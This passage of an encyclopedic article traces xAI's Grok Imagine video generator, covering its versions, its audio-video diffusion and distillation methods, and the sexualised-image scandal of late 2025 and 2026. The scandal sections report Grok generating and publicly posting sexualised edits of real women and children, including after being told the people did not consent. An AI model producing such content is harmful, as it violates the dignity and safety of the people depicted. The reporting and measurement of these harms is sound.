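Neither the announcement nor Musk's posts from the launch gave the videos' resolution, and the early testers didn't measure it. The only clue is again from November, when a user with early access showed a 15-second clip in "HD" and told others they would be able to make HD videos "soon". HD normally means at least 720p, so the clips in August were probably smaller, but this inference relies on one user's remark about a later version, and "HD" is a loose term.

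Every clip came with sound, but descriptions of it also differ. Schwartz mentioned "synced sound" and Techlomedia "native audio", terms that leave unclear whether people in the videos could talk. ETCentric reported ambient effects and background music but no dialogue, and compared the result to Adobe's Firefly rather than to Veo 3, which could produce conversations with matching lip movements. Timothy Beck Werth, a Mashable journalist who tried several of these tools, heard rough sound effects and gibberish in Grok's videos.

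These last two accounts could both be right if the model sometimes produced voice-like noise without real words. Nobody who tested the first version reported intelligible speech, and in November Musk was still promising "much improved sound". Techlomedia's phrase "native audio" is weak evidence about how the system worked, because a user might not have heard the difference if a second model had added the sound after the first had finished the video.

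### What testers found

Techlomedia reported that faces and bodies sometimes looked strange, with waxy skin and cartoon-like features. Werth thought the tool was suited mainly to memes and anime.

That week Werth also tested the prompt "Security camera footage of rabbits jumping on a trampoline at night", based on a popular kind of AI video at the time. Grok drew rabbits on trampolines but "completely failed to understand the 'security camera' part", Werth wrote in a post quoted by Cyber Daily. Asking for "Ring camera footage" or "black and white surveillance footage" made no difference. OpenAI's Sora did much better with the same prompt, and Veo 3 did best. Midjourney needed two attempts but got the grainy look right.

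Grok Imagine started from a still image, so it missed the surveillance look before any animation began. Either the image model couldn't draw in that style or the instruction was lost before reaching it, perhaps in a prompt rewriter. The test therefore showed little about how well the video model handled motion. The image-first method was not the cause, since Midjourney also animated stills and produced the surveillance look. The test used only one prompt, which isn't enough to rank four products.

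When TechCrunch asked Grok Imagine for pictures of a pregnant Donald Trump, it produced Trump holding a baby or standing next to a pregnant woman. Cyber Daily described this as a limit on content involving celebrities, but it could equally be poor prompt following.

Musk claimed that Grok Imagine made a video in a half to a quarter of the time that major competitors took to make an image. In testing, Werth found it significantly faster than its rivals for both images and videos, but did not publish timings that could confirm Musk's ratio.

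When a user compared Grok's videos with those of Google's Gemini, Musk replied that Grok Imagine was "still early beta" and "optimized for maximum fun". He thought it should be judged by how quickly someone could make a fun video to share, not by "visual/auditory perfection". On 3 August he added that the tool should get better almost every day, with a new build of the app every few days. The early tests are hard to compare because two testers a few days apart may have used different versions.

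The reply about Gemini, which NBC News Clone's *xAI teases Grok video generator* quotes in full, also mentioned a "heavy duty video model" that xAI planned to train on 110,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips. Musk expected the chips to come online the following month.

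## Version 0.9 and sound made with the picture (October 2025)

xAI announced its next video model, version 0.9, on 7 October 2025. Startup Recipe (2025), a South Korean news site, reproduced the company's posts. xAI promised "massive upgrades" over version 0.1 in picture quality, motion and sound, and made the model free on all its products. It did not state whether this was the "heavy duty video model" that Musk had talked about in August.

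Sound was the most important change. Startup Recipe reported that people in the clips could now speak and sing with matching lip movements. It also said that fast movement no longer badly distorted the picture, and that the model could imitate a camera shifting its focus. xAI's own example was a dragon with synchronised sound. This is an easier test than a talking person, because viewers don't know what a dragon should sound like but quickly notice when someone's lips don't match the words.

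Talking clips were already about a month old by then. Influencer Marketing Hub (2025) reproduced a post of 5 September in which the X account DogeDesigner wrote that Grok Imagine videos "can now talk" and recommended a new speech mode. On a personal web page, xAI researcher Hexiang Hu dates the release of 0.9 to September. xAI may have given users parts of the new model before announcing the version number, or the speech mode may have been a separate addition to 0.1. Musk first mentioned 0.9 on 5 or 6 October, depending on the report. The Hans India's *Grok Imagine 0.9 Launched by Elon Musk* noted that this was less than a week after OpenAI released its video generator Sora 2.

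Musk also encouraged people to open the Grok app in voice mode and speak their requests. Influencer Marketing Hub presented this as perhaps the most important part of 0.9, but speaking a request only replaces typing it and is separate from the sound in the videos.

The early evidence of better motion came from clips that xAI and its users chose to share. One user, quoted by Influencer Marketing Hub, praised a figure whose hips moved correctly and whose weight visibly shifted. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how often the model got such movement right.

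### Length, resolution and waiting time

xAI's posts gave no clip length, but it was probably still six seconds. Musk was promising longer videos in mid-November, and an early tester quoted by IBTimes UK wrote that other users would "soon" be able to choose between 6, 10, 12 and 15 seconds. When version 1.0 came out in February 2026, xAI wrote that videos were "now longer and higher resolution", according to TechSpot.

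The model's clips were below HD resolution. On 22 October, LatestLY (2025) reported a new function that enlarged finished clips to HD in less than ten seconds, which users wouldn't have needed if the clips were already HD. The exact resolution is less certain. BASENOR's *Grok Imagine Now Generates Videos* (2026), a post by a seller of Tesla accessories, gives 480p for the launch in August 2025. The post isn't a strong source, because it also describes the original product as a text-to-image tool, although the product made videos from the start. Still, 480p is plausible, because smaller frames take much less computation and xAI advertised the service's speed.

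Influencer Marketing Hub reported that a standard clip took as little as five seconds to make and a high-resolution one less than fifteen. KOCPC's *Grok Imagine v0.9 video generation model is here!* (2025) gives the same figures in almost the same words, so the two articles amount to one source. Neither describes a test, and it is unclear what "high-resolution" meant, since xAI hadn't yet introduced HD enlargement. ImagineArt, a company that resells access to video models, gives about 17 seconds per clip for a later version of Grok's video model. A reasonable guess for 0.9 is therefore five to twenty seconds per clip.

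### Three months, and who gets the credit

Ethan He told Latent Space in June 2026 that a few engineers had built 0.9 in three months, starting without data, infrastructure or a model. He had previously worked on Nvidia's Cosmos, which took about a year, so he already knew roughly what had to be done. The xAI team also held only about one short meeting a day and spent the rest of its time building.

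"No infrastructure" needs some qualification, since in the same interview Ethan He praised xAI's "very strong foundations" for handling data and running models. xAI had been training large language models for two years, so the team presumably lacked the video-specific parts but could use much of the rest.

Ethan He thought the number of iterations a team could complete in a day mattered most. In each iteration, the engineers collect new data or change the algorithm, train a model (perhaps a small one), and check whether it beats the previous one. More chips let them complete more iterations, which gives them more room for mistakes and more chances to find them.

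Most of the improvement came from finding small bugs in the programs that prepared the data and trained the model, and less came from new algorithms. Ethan He gave no examples, but a small bug could do a lot of damage. If a program that cuts long videos into clips cut the sound a fifth of a second later than the picture, it wouldn't crash, and training would appear to go well. But the network would learn the error and make videos in which each door makes a noise at the wrong moment, and correcting the cut would help far more than improving the network.

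The team set the schedule by working out the shortest time needed to acquire videos, have human labellers do their work, and train a model. Adding these times up gave the minimum number of days. Ethan He said the goal had not looked achievable at first.

How long the project took depends on when one starts counting. Zeeshan Patel, another former Nvidia engineer, joined xAI in May 2025 as the first hire of the new video team. LatestLY's *Zeeshan Patel Leaves xAI* (2026) quotes a farewell post in which Patel recalled a goal of building a leading video model from scratch in about three months. xAI announced 0.9 five months after Patel joined, but three months could be right if counted from the middle of the year, when Ethan He arrived. In July, according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025), xAI promised a coding model for August and a multimodal agent for September,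 with a video model to follow. The waitlist that opened later that month offered early access in October, and the team met that date.

There is also a dispute over who led the work. Latent Space introduced Ethan He as "the guy who led it", but Guodong Zhang, an xAI co-founder, corrected that description and credited Hexiang Hu. Zhang was in a good position to know. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026) reported that Zhang had overseen the image generation product and worked closely with Haotian Liu. Liu was already known for LLaVA, an early vision-language model, and had led Grok-3's image understanding work. Hu had come from Google and had been a core contributor to its image generator Imagen 3.

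LatestLY credited Patel with leading the development, but neither Patel nor Ethan He seems to have claimed that role. The word "led" came from people writing about them. In the quoted post, Patel described being the first hire. Ethan He spoke of "a few engineers" and of leading only a smaller team that later worked on long, interactive video.

The dispute affects how far to trust the interview. Ethan He saw the video model being built first-hand, and the account of three months and many small bugs doesn't depend on who was in charge. Ethan He may have known less than Zhang or Hu about the image generator, or about what xAI had running before mid-2025.

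### Making sound and picture together

The simplest way to add sound to a video is to use two models in sequence. The first makes a silent clip, and the second generates a soundtrack from it. This can work well for rain or footsteps, but speech is a problem because the first model draws a moving mouth without a sentence for it to fit, and the second then has to match words to lip movements that may not fit any. Such a design could explain the gibberish that Mashable's tester heard in version 0.1, although a poorly trained model that generates picture and sound together might do the same.

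Ethan He described 0.9 as a joint model, meaning one network generates both picture and sound. xAI hasn't published the design, but a typical joint diffusion model extends the method that image generators use. One compressor turns the frames into picture tokens, and another turns the soundtrack into sound tokens. During training, the program adds noise to both sets of tokens, and the network learns to remove it from both at once. Since the network compares all the tokens with each other, it can use each set to clean up the other.

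To make a new clip, the program starts with random noise for both the picture and the sound. The first few steps might establish roughly when a character's mouth opens. Later steps can then turn the sound at that moment into a syllable that fits the mouth's movement, while still adjusting the mouth to match. At the end, one decoder produces the frames and another produces the soundtrack.

Ethan He believed that 0.9 was the first model of this kind to reach many users. That is doubtful, since Google's Veo 3 was already producing conversations with matching lip movements when xAI released version 0.1 in August. The claim could be true only if Veo 3 worked differently internally or had far fewer users.

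The first difficulty is that sound includes two kinds of material, speech and music. Ethan He compared speech to text tokens "with some characteristics" added. A sentence consists of words from a finite list, and a language model is good at choosing the next item from a list. Music has no such list because pitch, loudness and timbre all vary smoothly, and a small change in any of them is audible. That is why chatbots can hold a spoken conversation well but usually sing badly.

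The interviewers objected that speech also contains hesitation and anger, which no transcript captures, and Ethan He conceded that the comparison was only "largely" true. Ethan He also went too far in saying that one cannot model music as discrete tokens. Pictures vary just as smoothly, yet Nvidia's autoregressive Cosmos models still worked with rounded tokens, with some loss of sharpness. It would be fairer to say that rounding degrades music more than speech.

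The second difficulty is captions, because most of the vision-language models that write them can't process sound. According to Ethan He, language models that accept sound can often roughly identify a song but are very bad at describing its beat, tone and details. The Cosmos labellers wrote their descriptions with a blind person in mind, and the equivalent for sound would let a deaf person work out how the music goes.

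Very few captions come close to that. "Upbeat guitar music" fits thousands of recordings, so a network trained on such captions learns little about how those recordings differ, and a user who asks for a slow waltz on a badly tuned piano may get any piano piece. Speech is again easier to caption, because software can transcribe it almost word for word. Ethan He said that describing other sounds took a lot of work by both people and machines.

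Timing is the third difficulty. Sound has to match the picture at every moment, and a crash half a second after a plate hits the floor is plainly wrong. A caption only has to match the video as a whole, so "a man drops a plate and swears" is a good description even though it doesn't say when the plate lands.

The network therefore has to match sound tokens to picture tokens, which come at a different rate. Suppose a clip has 24 frames per second and the compressor merges them in groups of four, leaving six picture steps per second, each covering about 167 milliseconds. If the sound compressor produces 48 tokens per second, eight sound tokens belong to each picture step, and the 49th sound token goes with the seventh picture step. One common solution is to label every token with its time in the clip instead of its place in its own sequence. Ethan He said only that engineers have to design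 the model to be aware of time.

Researchers have since developed ways to measure all this. *DreamX-Creator 1.0* (2026), a paper on another joint model, uses a separate test for each kind of error. To check the words, a speech recogniser transcribes the generated clip, and a program compares the transcript with the intended line:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) / words in the intended line

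If the line has twelve words and the character gets one wrong and leaves out two, the rate is 3/12, or 25%. A second score, computed by a neural network, measures how well the lip movements fit the voice. A third estimates how far out of sync the sound and picture are overall, including during events like the falling plate.

*BRITE* (2026) tests video generators with prompts for implausible scenes and asks separate questions about the action, the sound and the timing. For a barking dog, for example, it asks whether there is any barking and whether it happens at the right moment. The benchmark also counts how often a clip scores higher for its action than for its sound. The five models it tested included Sora 2 and Veo 3.1 but no version of Grok Imagine.

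xAI's announcement contained no scores of this kind, so "synced" remained the company's own description. Musk also continued to promise better sound in November, five weeks after the release. The problem wasn't limited to xAI. One of the Latent Space interviewers still used the sound to recognise AI-generated videos in 2026, particularly those from Sora.

### From a hundred steps to a handful

A diffusion model that needs about 100 steps to make a clip, and runs a large network over the entire clip at each step, can't easily finish in five seconds. Developers therefore use step distillation to train a second, faster version of the model. Ethan He called this the biggest source of speed when a model is in use.

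Running the original model with fewer, larger steps is faster but gives poor results. At the start there is only noise, and countless different videos would fit the prompt. The network's best single prediction is roughly an average of them, which is a blur. After a small step towards the blur, fewer videos remain possible, and the next prediction is a little more definite. The direction changes with each new prediction, so a program that takes one huge step in the first direction ends up with the blur.

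*VidGuard-R1* (2025), a paper on detecting AI-generated videos, gives a rough idea of how slowly a clip takes shape. Its training data included clips taken from two open video models partway through generation. The researchers labelled these with their own estimates of quality, which rose from 20% at step 10 to 95% at step 50. Stopping early isn't quite the same as taking larger steps, but a developer who cut the process to ten steps should not expect a finished video.

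In step distillation, the original model is the teacher and the faster one is the student, which usually begins as a copy of the teacher. Both start from the same prompt and the same noise, but the teacher takes 100 steps and the student takes ten. Training then adjusts the student to bring its result closer to the teacher's. After many examples, each student step achieves about as much as ten teacher steps.

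Ethan He says the student needs only ten steps, where the teacher needed 100, because it has an easier job. It only has to learn what one fixed model does, while the teacher had to learn from the whole variety of videos on the internet. The student's target is also less ambiguous, because with the usual flow-matching method the teacher always produces the same video from a given prompt and field of noise. The student can therefore aim for that one video instead of an average of many.

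The process often includes two other methods. A consistency model learns to jump from any point along the way directly to the finished result. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, trains a second network to distinguish generated pictures from real ones, and trains the generator to make pictures that the second network classifies as real. Ethan He pointed out that this is easier than reproducing a particular picture, since the output only has to look real. But the generator can succeed with a narrow range of results, so a fast model may offer less variety when a user asks for several versions.

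Cosmos had eight-step and four-step versions, and Ethan He said one step was enough for some simpler tasks, such as turning one image into another. Going from 100 steps to four cuts the main computation by a factor of 25, but the user's wait shrinks by less. Suppose each step takes half a second, and rewriting the prompt and decoding the result take another three seconds. The wait falls from 53 seconds at 100 steps to seven at eight steps and five at four steps. At four steps, most of the wait comes from work that step distillation doesn't speed up.

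Ethan He came close to confirming that xAI used the method. When an interviewer attributed the speed of Grok's image generator mainly to distillation and efficient serving, Ethan He agreed that distillation contributed, along with the skill of the engineers who ran the models. He also mentioned "thinking", in which some rival image generators plan a picture with a language model before drawing it, sometimes for minutes. A generator that skips this step is faster but may handle complicated requests less well. For 0.9, the short, small clips must have helped too.

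### Was Aurora underneath?

Some of the evidence for Aurora comes directly from xAI. On 28 July 2025, its Grok account on X announced that video generation was coming through Imagine, "powered by Aurora", a phrase both Gülen and NBC News Clone quoted. But the announcement came before the release of version 0.1 and more than two months before the release of version 0.9.

Others extended the claim to later versions. Everypixel Journal named Aurora as the product's engine. Influencer Marketing Hub wrote that 0.9 ran on a "new Aurora engine", which it described as a rendering system optimised for real-time generation and synchronised sound, and KOCPC repeated the phrase almost word for word. Neither gave a source, and their description doesn't match that of xAI, which had introduced Aurora as a network that predicts text and image tokens and had never mentioned sound.

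ImagineArt makes the strongest claims, stating that Grok's video model is Aurora, that it predicts frames in sequence instead of using diffusion, and that this explains its speed. The explanation is unconvincing because distilled diffusion would account for the short waits at least as well. Basic token-by-token generation takes thousands of passes through the network even for a short clip, while a distilled diffusion model needs fewer than ten, although each pass takes more computation. A model can also combine the two approaches by generating a video section by section and using diffusion within each section.

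*Grok Imagine Image*, a page in the online model catalogue LLM Reference, contradicts ImagineArt by listing xAI's image generator as a diffusion model. It also gives a release date of 15 December 2024, a few days after Aurora's, so it appears to have merged two generations of the product. Neither page gives a basis for its claim about the model's architecture, so both are weak evidence. ETCentric wrote that Imagine had replaced Aurora, but that claim depended on the doubtful report of Aurora's retirement in May.

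Accounts from two people who built 0.9 are better evidence, and they make it likely that its video model was new and not an adaptation of Aurora. Ethan He called 0.9 Grok Imagine's first model and said there had been no model to start from. Patel also spoke of building from scratch, and Storyboard18's *Ex-Nvidia engineer exits Elon Musk’s xAI nine months after building Grok Imagine* (2026) reported that Patel described 0.9 as the team's initial version, which later evolved into 1.0.

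It is unclear which model made the still pictures. When Ethan He said there was "no model", he must have meant no video model, or none that the team wanted to build on, because xAI's image generator Aurora had been running since December 2024. Developers normally build a video model from an image model, so xAI may have trained a new image model or used some part of Aurora. Ethan He declined to describe the design.

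Hu's page shows that at least one researcher worked on both Aurora and the later models. It lists Aurora, the editing function added in February 2025, and the image and video generation of versions 0.9 and 1.0. This doesn't establish that the models are related, because the page lists them as separate releases and the same person can work on unrelated models.

Even the type of model is uncertain. Ethan He presented diffusion transformers as the standard method and discussed step distillation, which applies to diffusion, so 0.9 probably generated its video by diffusion. That would be a clear break from the token prediction xAI had described for Aurora, but the two models could still be connected, since one network can use both methods, as Tencent's HunyuanImage 3.0 does.

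The origin of version 0.1 is harder to establish. The only direct evidence is the Grok account's statement. Version 0.1 always began with a still picture, so Aurora could have made the picture while another model animated it. In that case, "powered by Aurora" would have been a loose but true description of the whole feature. Alternatively, xAI may have taught Aurora to produce video, or may have been using the name for all its generators.

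If a second model did the animation, it may have used Hotshot's technology, which xAI had owned since March. It may instead have been an early version of the new team's model, since Patel's three months, counted from May, would have ended in August, when 0.1 came out. But Patel and Ethan He both regarded 0.9 as the beginning, which suggests that they did not consider 0.1 their own work. xAI could also have licensed a model from another company, as it had with FLUX, though there is no evidence that it did.

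## Sexualised images and the limits placed on the tool (August 2025 onward)

xAI employee Mati Roy wrote in a since-deleted post that Grok Imagine's Spicy mode, released in August 2025, "can do nudity". On 5 August, Jess Weatherbed of The Verge reported getting topless videos of the singer Taylor Swift on the first attempt, without asking for nudity. Weatherbed added that Google's Veo and OpenAI's Sora had safeguards against nudity and celebrity deepfakes.

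Nine days later, 15 consumer, privacy and child-safety organisations asked the Federal Trade Commission, federal prosecutors and attorneys general to investigate. Their letter, the Consumer Federation of America's *Urgent request for investigation into xAI’s “Grok Imagine”* (2025), describes a test on 11 August. Spicy mode was unavailable for real photos that users uploaded, but it made nude videos from pictures that Grok had generated, which could look like particular people. The groups warned that the limit on uploads was "a small moderation choice that can be made at any moment", and that removing it would bring a flood of deepfakes.

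They also objected to the age check. The phone app asked for a year of birth, with 2000 already selected, and the website showed two buttons with the one for adults highlighted. The groups thought the age check might break a federal law on children's privacy, and that the videos might break 38 states' laws against AI-made intimate images of people who had not consented. They also complained that xAI had trained the model on people's photos without permission, but they could only infer this because xAI doesn't disclose its training data.

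Their main warning came true within five months, through still pictures that Grok edited and posted on X rather than through Spicy videos.

### December 2025 and January 2026

Grok has its own account on X, which replies publicly to posts that mention it. As early as May 2025, some people were using it to undress women in photographs. In late December, Musk announced a feature that let users edit any image on X with one click. Many users then asked Grok to take the clothes off women and children in real photographs, or to put them in bikinis and sexual poses, and Grok's account posted the results.

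A New York Times investigation, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), dates the surge in interest to 31 December. Musk shared two of Grok's pictures that day, one of himself in a bikini and one of a SpaceX rocket with an undressed woman's body on top. Grok's account posted 311,762 images of all kinds in the nine days before, and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January.

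The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British campaign group, instead dates the surge to 29 December, when the editing feature was new. It counted 4.6 million images from that day to 8 January. If the two counts are comparable, Grok posted roughly 16,000 images a day before the feature, 100,000 a day on 29 and 30 December, and 490,000 a day after Musk's posts. Both dates therefore seem to matter, although these figures can't show how much of the later rise Musk caused.

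Early observers saw only part of this. Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-generated content, looked through Grok's public photo tab at the end of December and saw about one non-consensual sexualised image a minute, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk's Grok is generating sexualized images of real women on X*. The non-profit AI Forensics found that 55% of the images of people showed someone in underwear, a bikini or similar clothing, and that 81% of those people appeared to be women. It also found that 2% of images showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger, some of them under five.

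On 3 January, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quoted a post from Grok's account: "We've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them." A language model writes that account's posts, so this is weak evidence of what xAI's staff knew or were doing, even though the "we" makes it sound like a company statement. xAI itself answered journalists with an automatic message, "Legacy Media Lies". Musk laughed at a picture of a toaster in a bikini and later, as Techdirt recounts, warned that people who used Grok to make illegal content would "suffer consequences".

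On 6 January Nikita Bier, X's head of product, announced that the site had just had its highest engagement ever, but did not mention the images. By that day, *Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images* (Chan, 2026) was reporting criticism from governments around the world.

### Why it happened on such a scale

Software for undressing people in photographs had existed for years, but xAI's product was much easier to use and showed the results to far more people. Any user could apply the new feature to pictures that other people had posted of themselves on X, without finding a special website or having a copy of the photograph.

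Grok posted the pictures as public replies, which made the harm worse. Tom's Guide pointed out that other image editors give the result to the person who asked, whereas X distributed Grok's pictures immediately. The woman in the photograph could find the altered version in the replies to her own post, where her friends and colleagues could also see it. Other users could see from each reply what Grok would do.

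Grok also refused few requests. It usually declined to make fully nude pictures but would put people in revealing clothes, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed Updated* notes that simple requests worked, so users didn't have to get round any safeguard. About 83% of the people making requests appeared to be men.

Virginia, which later sued, partly blames Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives its chatbot. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports that Virginia's lawyers quoted instructions, published by the companies themselves, telling Grok to "assume good intent" and not to treat words such as "teenage" or "girl" as necessarily meaning a minor. Whether these instructions caused particular images is for the court to decide.

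xAI also had few people working on the problem. According to internal documents that the Washington Post described, the team responsible for preventing major harms had two or three members for most of 2025. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, contrasts this with an estimated 83.5 million monthly users at the end of that year.

Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for such material, hosted 43,000 sexual deepfake videos at its peak in 2023, according to Conger and colleagues. Grok's account was posting several times that many sexualised images every day, though the comparison is loose because a video takes more work to make than a picture.

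### Three million images

The best-known figure for the scale of the scandal comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), published on 22 January. The figure is based on a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok posted on X between 29 December and 8 January.

The researchers counted an image as sexualised if it was photorealistic and showed a person in a sexual position or situation, a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, or sexual fluids. An AI model, which Red Hot Cyber's *The Grok scandal* (2026) identifies as OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, sorted the images. For images of children, the researchers also checked by hand that the person was clearly under 18.

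The sample contained 12,995 sexualised images (65%) and 101 that appeared to show children (0.5%). Each sampled image represents about 231 on X. Applying the sample's percentages to all 4.6 million images gives about 3,003,000 sexualised images, or 190 a minute over 11 days, and about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

With a sample this large, chance alone would usually shift the total by no more than about 30,000. The figure for children is less certain because it depends on only 101 images, and the usual margin of error puts it between about 19,000 and 28,000.

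Mistakes by the AI model could matter more. The researchers gave its accuracy as an F1 score of 95%. This score combines precision (P), the share of flagged images that really were sexualised, with recall (R), the share of sexualised images that the model flagged:

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

A model with 93% precision and 97% recall would have this score and count about 4% too many images, or 120,000 out of three million. If the two rates were reversed, it would count too few. Either way, the total would be close to three million.

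The figure is hard to interpret because the researchers didn't see the prompts or the original photographs. They couldn't tell which images showed real people, whether those people had consented, or whether the originals were already sexualised. The definition is also broad enough to include a picture of a woman in a bikini made for a user who had asked only for an imaginary volleyball player on a beach.

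Some later reports overlooked these limits. Red Hot Cyber called the three million images "sexually explicit", but a picture of someone in swimwear usually isn't explicit. Vergnolle wrote of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but the Center had given an estimate, not a minimum, and had not judged how many of the images were illegal.

Conger and colleagues used two AI models on 525,000 of Grok's images from 1 to 7 January, one to detect women and the other to detect sexual content, and reporters checked a selection by hand. The team estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million over nine days, probably contained sexualised images of women. Their figure is lower than the Center's partly because it leaves out men and children and covers two fewer days. It is a valuable separate check because the Center is a campaign group in a long dispute with Musk.

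Musk sued the Center in 2023 over its research on hate speech on X. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January 2026. Klasfeld (2026) reported in *Saturday Rewind* that US Secretary of State Marco Rubio had since imposed sanctions on the group's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, over its criticism of Musk.

Neither X nor xAI responded to the New York Times about the estimates. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* advised some caution because an AI tool had sorted the images. On 14 January, before the Center published, Musk said he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors made by Grok. This doesn't contradict the Center's figure, which includes images of children in swimwear and underwear. On 15 January, 29% of the posts with sexualised images of children in the sample were still on X. Even after X removed a post, the image often remained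 available at its direct web address.

### xAI's limits and how well they worked

On 9 January xAI began requiring a paid subscription for image requests made to Grok's X account. Nolan (2026) quoted Grok's announcement that image generation and editing were "currently limited to paying subscribers". However, people who didn't pay could still use the edit button on X, as well as Grok's website and app.

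The number of images fell considerably. But AI Forensics found that subscribers, who had previously made 22% of the images, now made nearly all of them. It concluded that X had "monetized the restriction rather than removing the capability". A subscription gives the company a payment record, which may discourage some people, but it doesn't help the person in the photograph.

The second limit followed on 14 January and applied to subscribers too. X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit images of real people to put them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. In countries where such pictures are illegal, X would also block users from generating them from scratch.

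On X, the measures had a clear effect. In AI Forensics' samples, the share of Grok's images showing people in minimal clothing fell from around half at the turn of the year to below 10% on 13 and 14 January. The second limit must have come too late to explain most of the fall, so xAI had probably tightened something else without announcing it. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still made pictures of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

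The limits did not cover Grok's website or app, where people could make pictures in private. In *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images*, Desmarais (2026) reported on a think tank's mid-January analysis, in which an overwhelming majority of the content users had made with Grok showed nudity or sexual activity.

Nine journalists ran the most systematic test after X had announced the new limits. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes how they gave Grok a series of prompts and explicitly warned it that the people in the photographs did not consent. According to Malwarebytes, a security company that summarised the results, Grok made sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts in the first round. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had told it that the person was vulnerable or that the pictures would humiliate them.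 In a second round five days later, it did so for 29 of 43 prompts. OpenAI's, Google's and Meta's systems refused the same prompts.

The success rate fell from 82% to 67% between rounds, but with so few prompts the drop could be due to chance. The test also doesn't measure how often ordinary users got such pictures, since the reporters deliberately wrote prompts that a system with good safeguards should refuse. That makes it a better test of the safeguards than a count of public posts, because the reporters stated whether the person had consented and Grok didn't have to infer it. Reuters published the results on 3 February, one day after xAI launched Grok Imagine 1.0.

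By 19 March, xAI had also limited Grok Imagine on its website and app to subscribers. In June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and one American politician still available on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) ("Despite its promises, Grok continues to host non-consensual sexual deepfakes"). Deleting old files is a separate task from blocking new ones, so this finding alone is weak evidence of what Grok would still make. But in September, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection reported that Grok was still generating banned content, according to Hutchinson's *X continues to host CSAM content* (2026).

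xAI also had a commercial reason not to forbid sexual content altogether. Bell (2026), in *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think*, cited a report that adult uses made up "well over half" of traffic. Most of that may involve imaginary people or consenting adults. But a company that permits nudity has to determine, for every picture, whether the person is real and whether they are an adult. A competitor that refuses all nudity can avoid most of those decisions.

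### Blocks in Asia and investigations in Europe

On 10 January, Indonesia became the first country to block Grok. Malaysia followed the next day, and the Philippines on 16 January. The Philippines lifted its block on 21 January after xAI promised to remove certain tools, Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January after X added safeguards, and Indonesia restored access on 1 February. The first two blocks may have helped bring about the limit of 14 January, but British and American officials were also pressing the company that week.

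The British regulator Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January under the Online Safety Act, a 2023 law that requires websites to protect users from illegal content. Invezz (2026) reported a maximum fine of £18 million or 10% of X's global revenue, whichever is higher. Ofcom said it must gather evidence, issue a provisional decision and let the company respond before making a final decision.

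MLex's *UK online safety probe into X's Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI* (2026) reported that Ofcom's investigation covered whether X had assessed and reduced the risk of deepfakes spreading on its site, but did not cover xAI. Ofcom said the law restricted its power to investigate the making of illegal images by standalone chatbots. Grok's separate website and app, where xAI's limits were weakest, were therefore largely outside Ofcom's powers. Britain's data protection regulator opened investigations into both X and xAI on 3 February. On 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom narrowed its case to X's duties on illegal content and on complaints and reporting. The case was then still open.

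On 26 January, the European Commission announced an investigation under the Digital Services Act. RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images* explains that the act obliges large platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including the spread of illegal content. Vergnolle found that none of X's three published annual risk reports assessed Grok. One of the reports rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

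Vergnolle argues that X had to assess Grok because it is either part of X's service or a system closely connected to it. X might respond that Grok is another company's product. If the Commission accepts that argument, a platform could leave a risky feature out of its reports by assigning it to a sister company.

The Commission had not decided the case by 3 December 2026. That week an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools, which make people in photographs appear undressed, came into force. Vergnolle questioned whether Europe needed another rule when it had not enforced the existing ones, and noted that the US government was pressing European regulators to enforce the Act less strictly.

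In France, ministers reported Grok's output to prosecutors on 2 January, and the prosecutors added sexual deepfakes to an existing criminal investigation into X's algorithms and data handling. On 3 February, investigators searched X's Paris offices with help from Europol, the EU's police agency. The prosecutors summoned Musk and X's former chief executive Linda Yaccarino to a hearing on 20 April. Musk did not attend, and the prosecutors said they would continue without the people they had summoned.

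Canada reached a conclusion sooner. On 11 June its Privacy Commissioner found that Grok's image generation had violated Canadian privacy law.

### Lawsuits in the United States

American cases depend on whether the user or the toolmaker is responsible for an image. California's attorney general opened an investigation on 14 January, and on 23 January 35 attorneys general called on xAI to stop Grok from generating sexual deepfakes. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, had already sued over fake sexualised images. In March three teenagers from Tennessee sued over images that a Grok user had made from their pictures, and the city of Baltimore brought a consumer protection case.

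xAI places the responsibility on users. In July it sued a man in South Carolina, alleging that he had used Grok to make child sexual abuse material. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, noted that xAI was at the same time defending itself against people who argued the opposite. According to Techdirt, police had also arrested several users, in some cases after X reported them to the American clearing house for such material.

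A person who asks for an illegal image may be committing a crime, and the company may still have been careless in building a tool that supplied it. The refusals by OpenAI's, Google's and Meta's systems in the Reuters test help the plaintiffs because they show that blocking such requests was technically possible.

A survivor of child sexual abuse alleged in September that Grok had used photographs of her to generate new illegal images (Robins-Early, 2026, *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk’s AI chatbot used photos*). Outsiders can't check this without access to xAI's training data.

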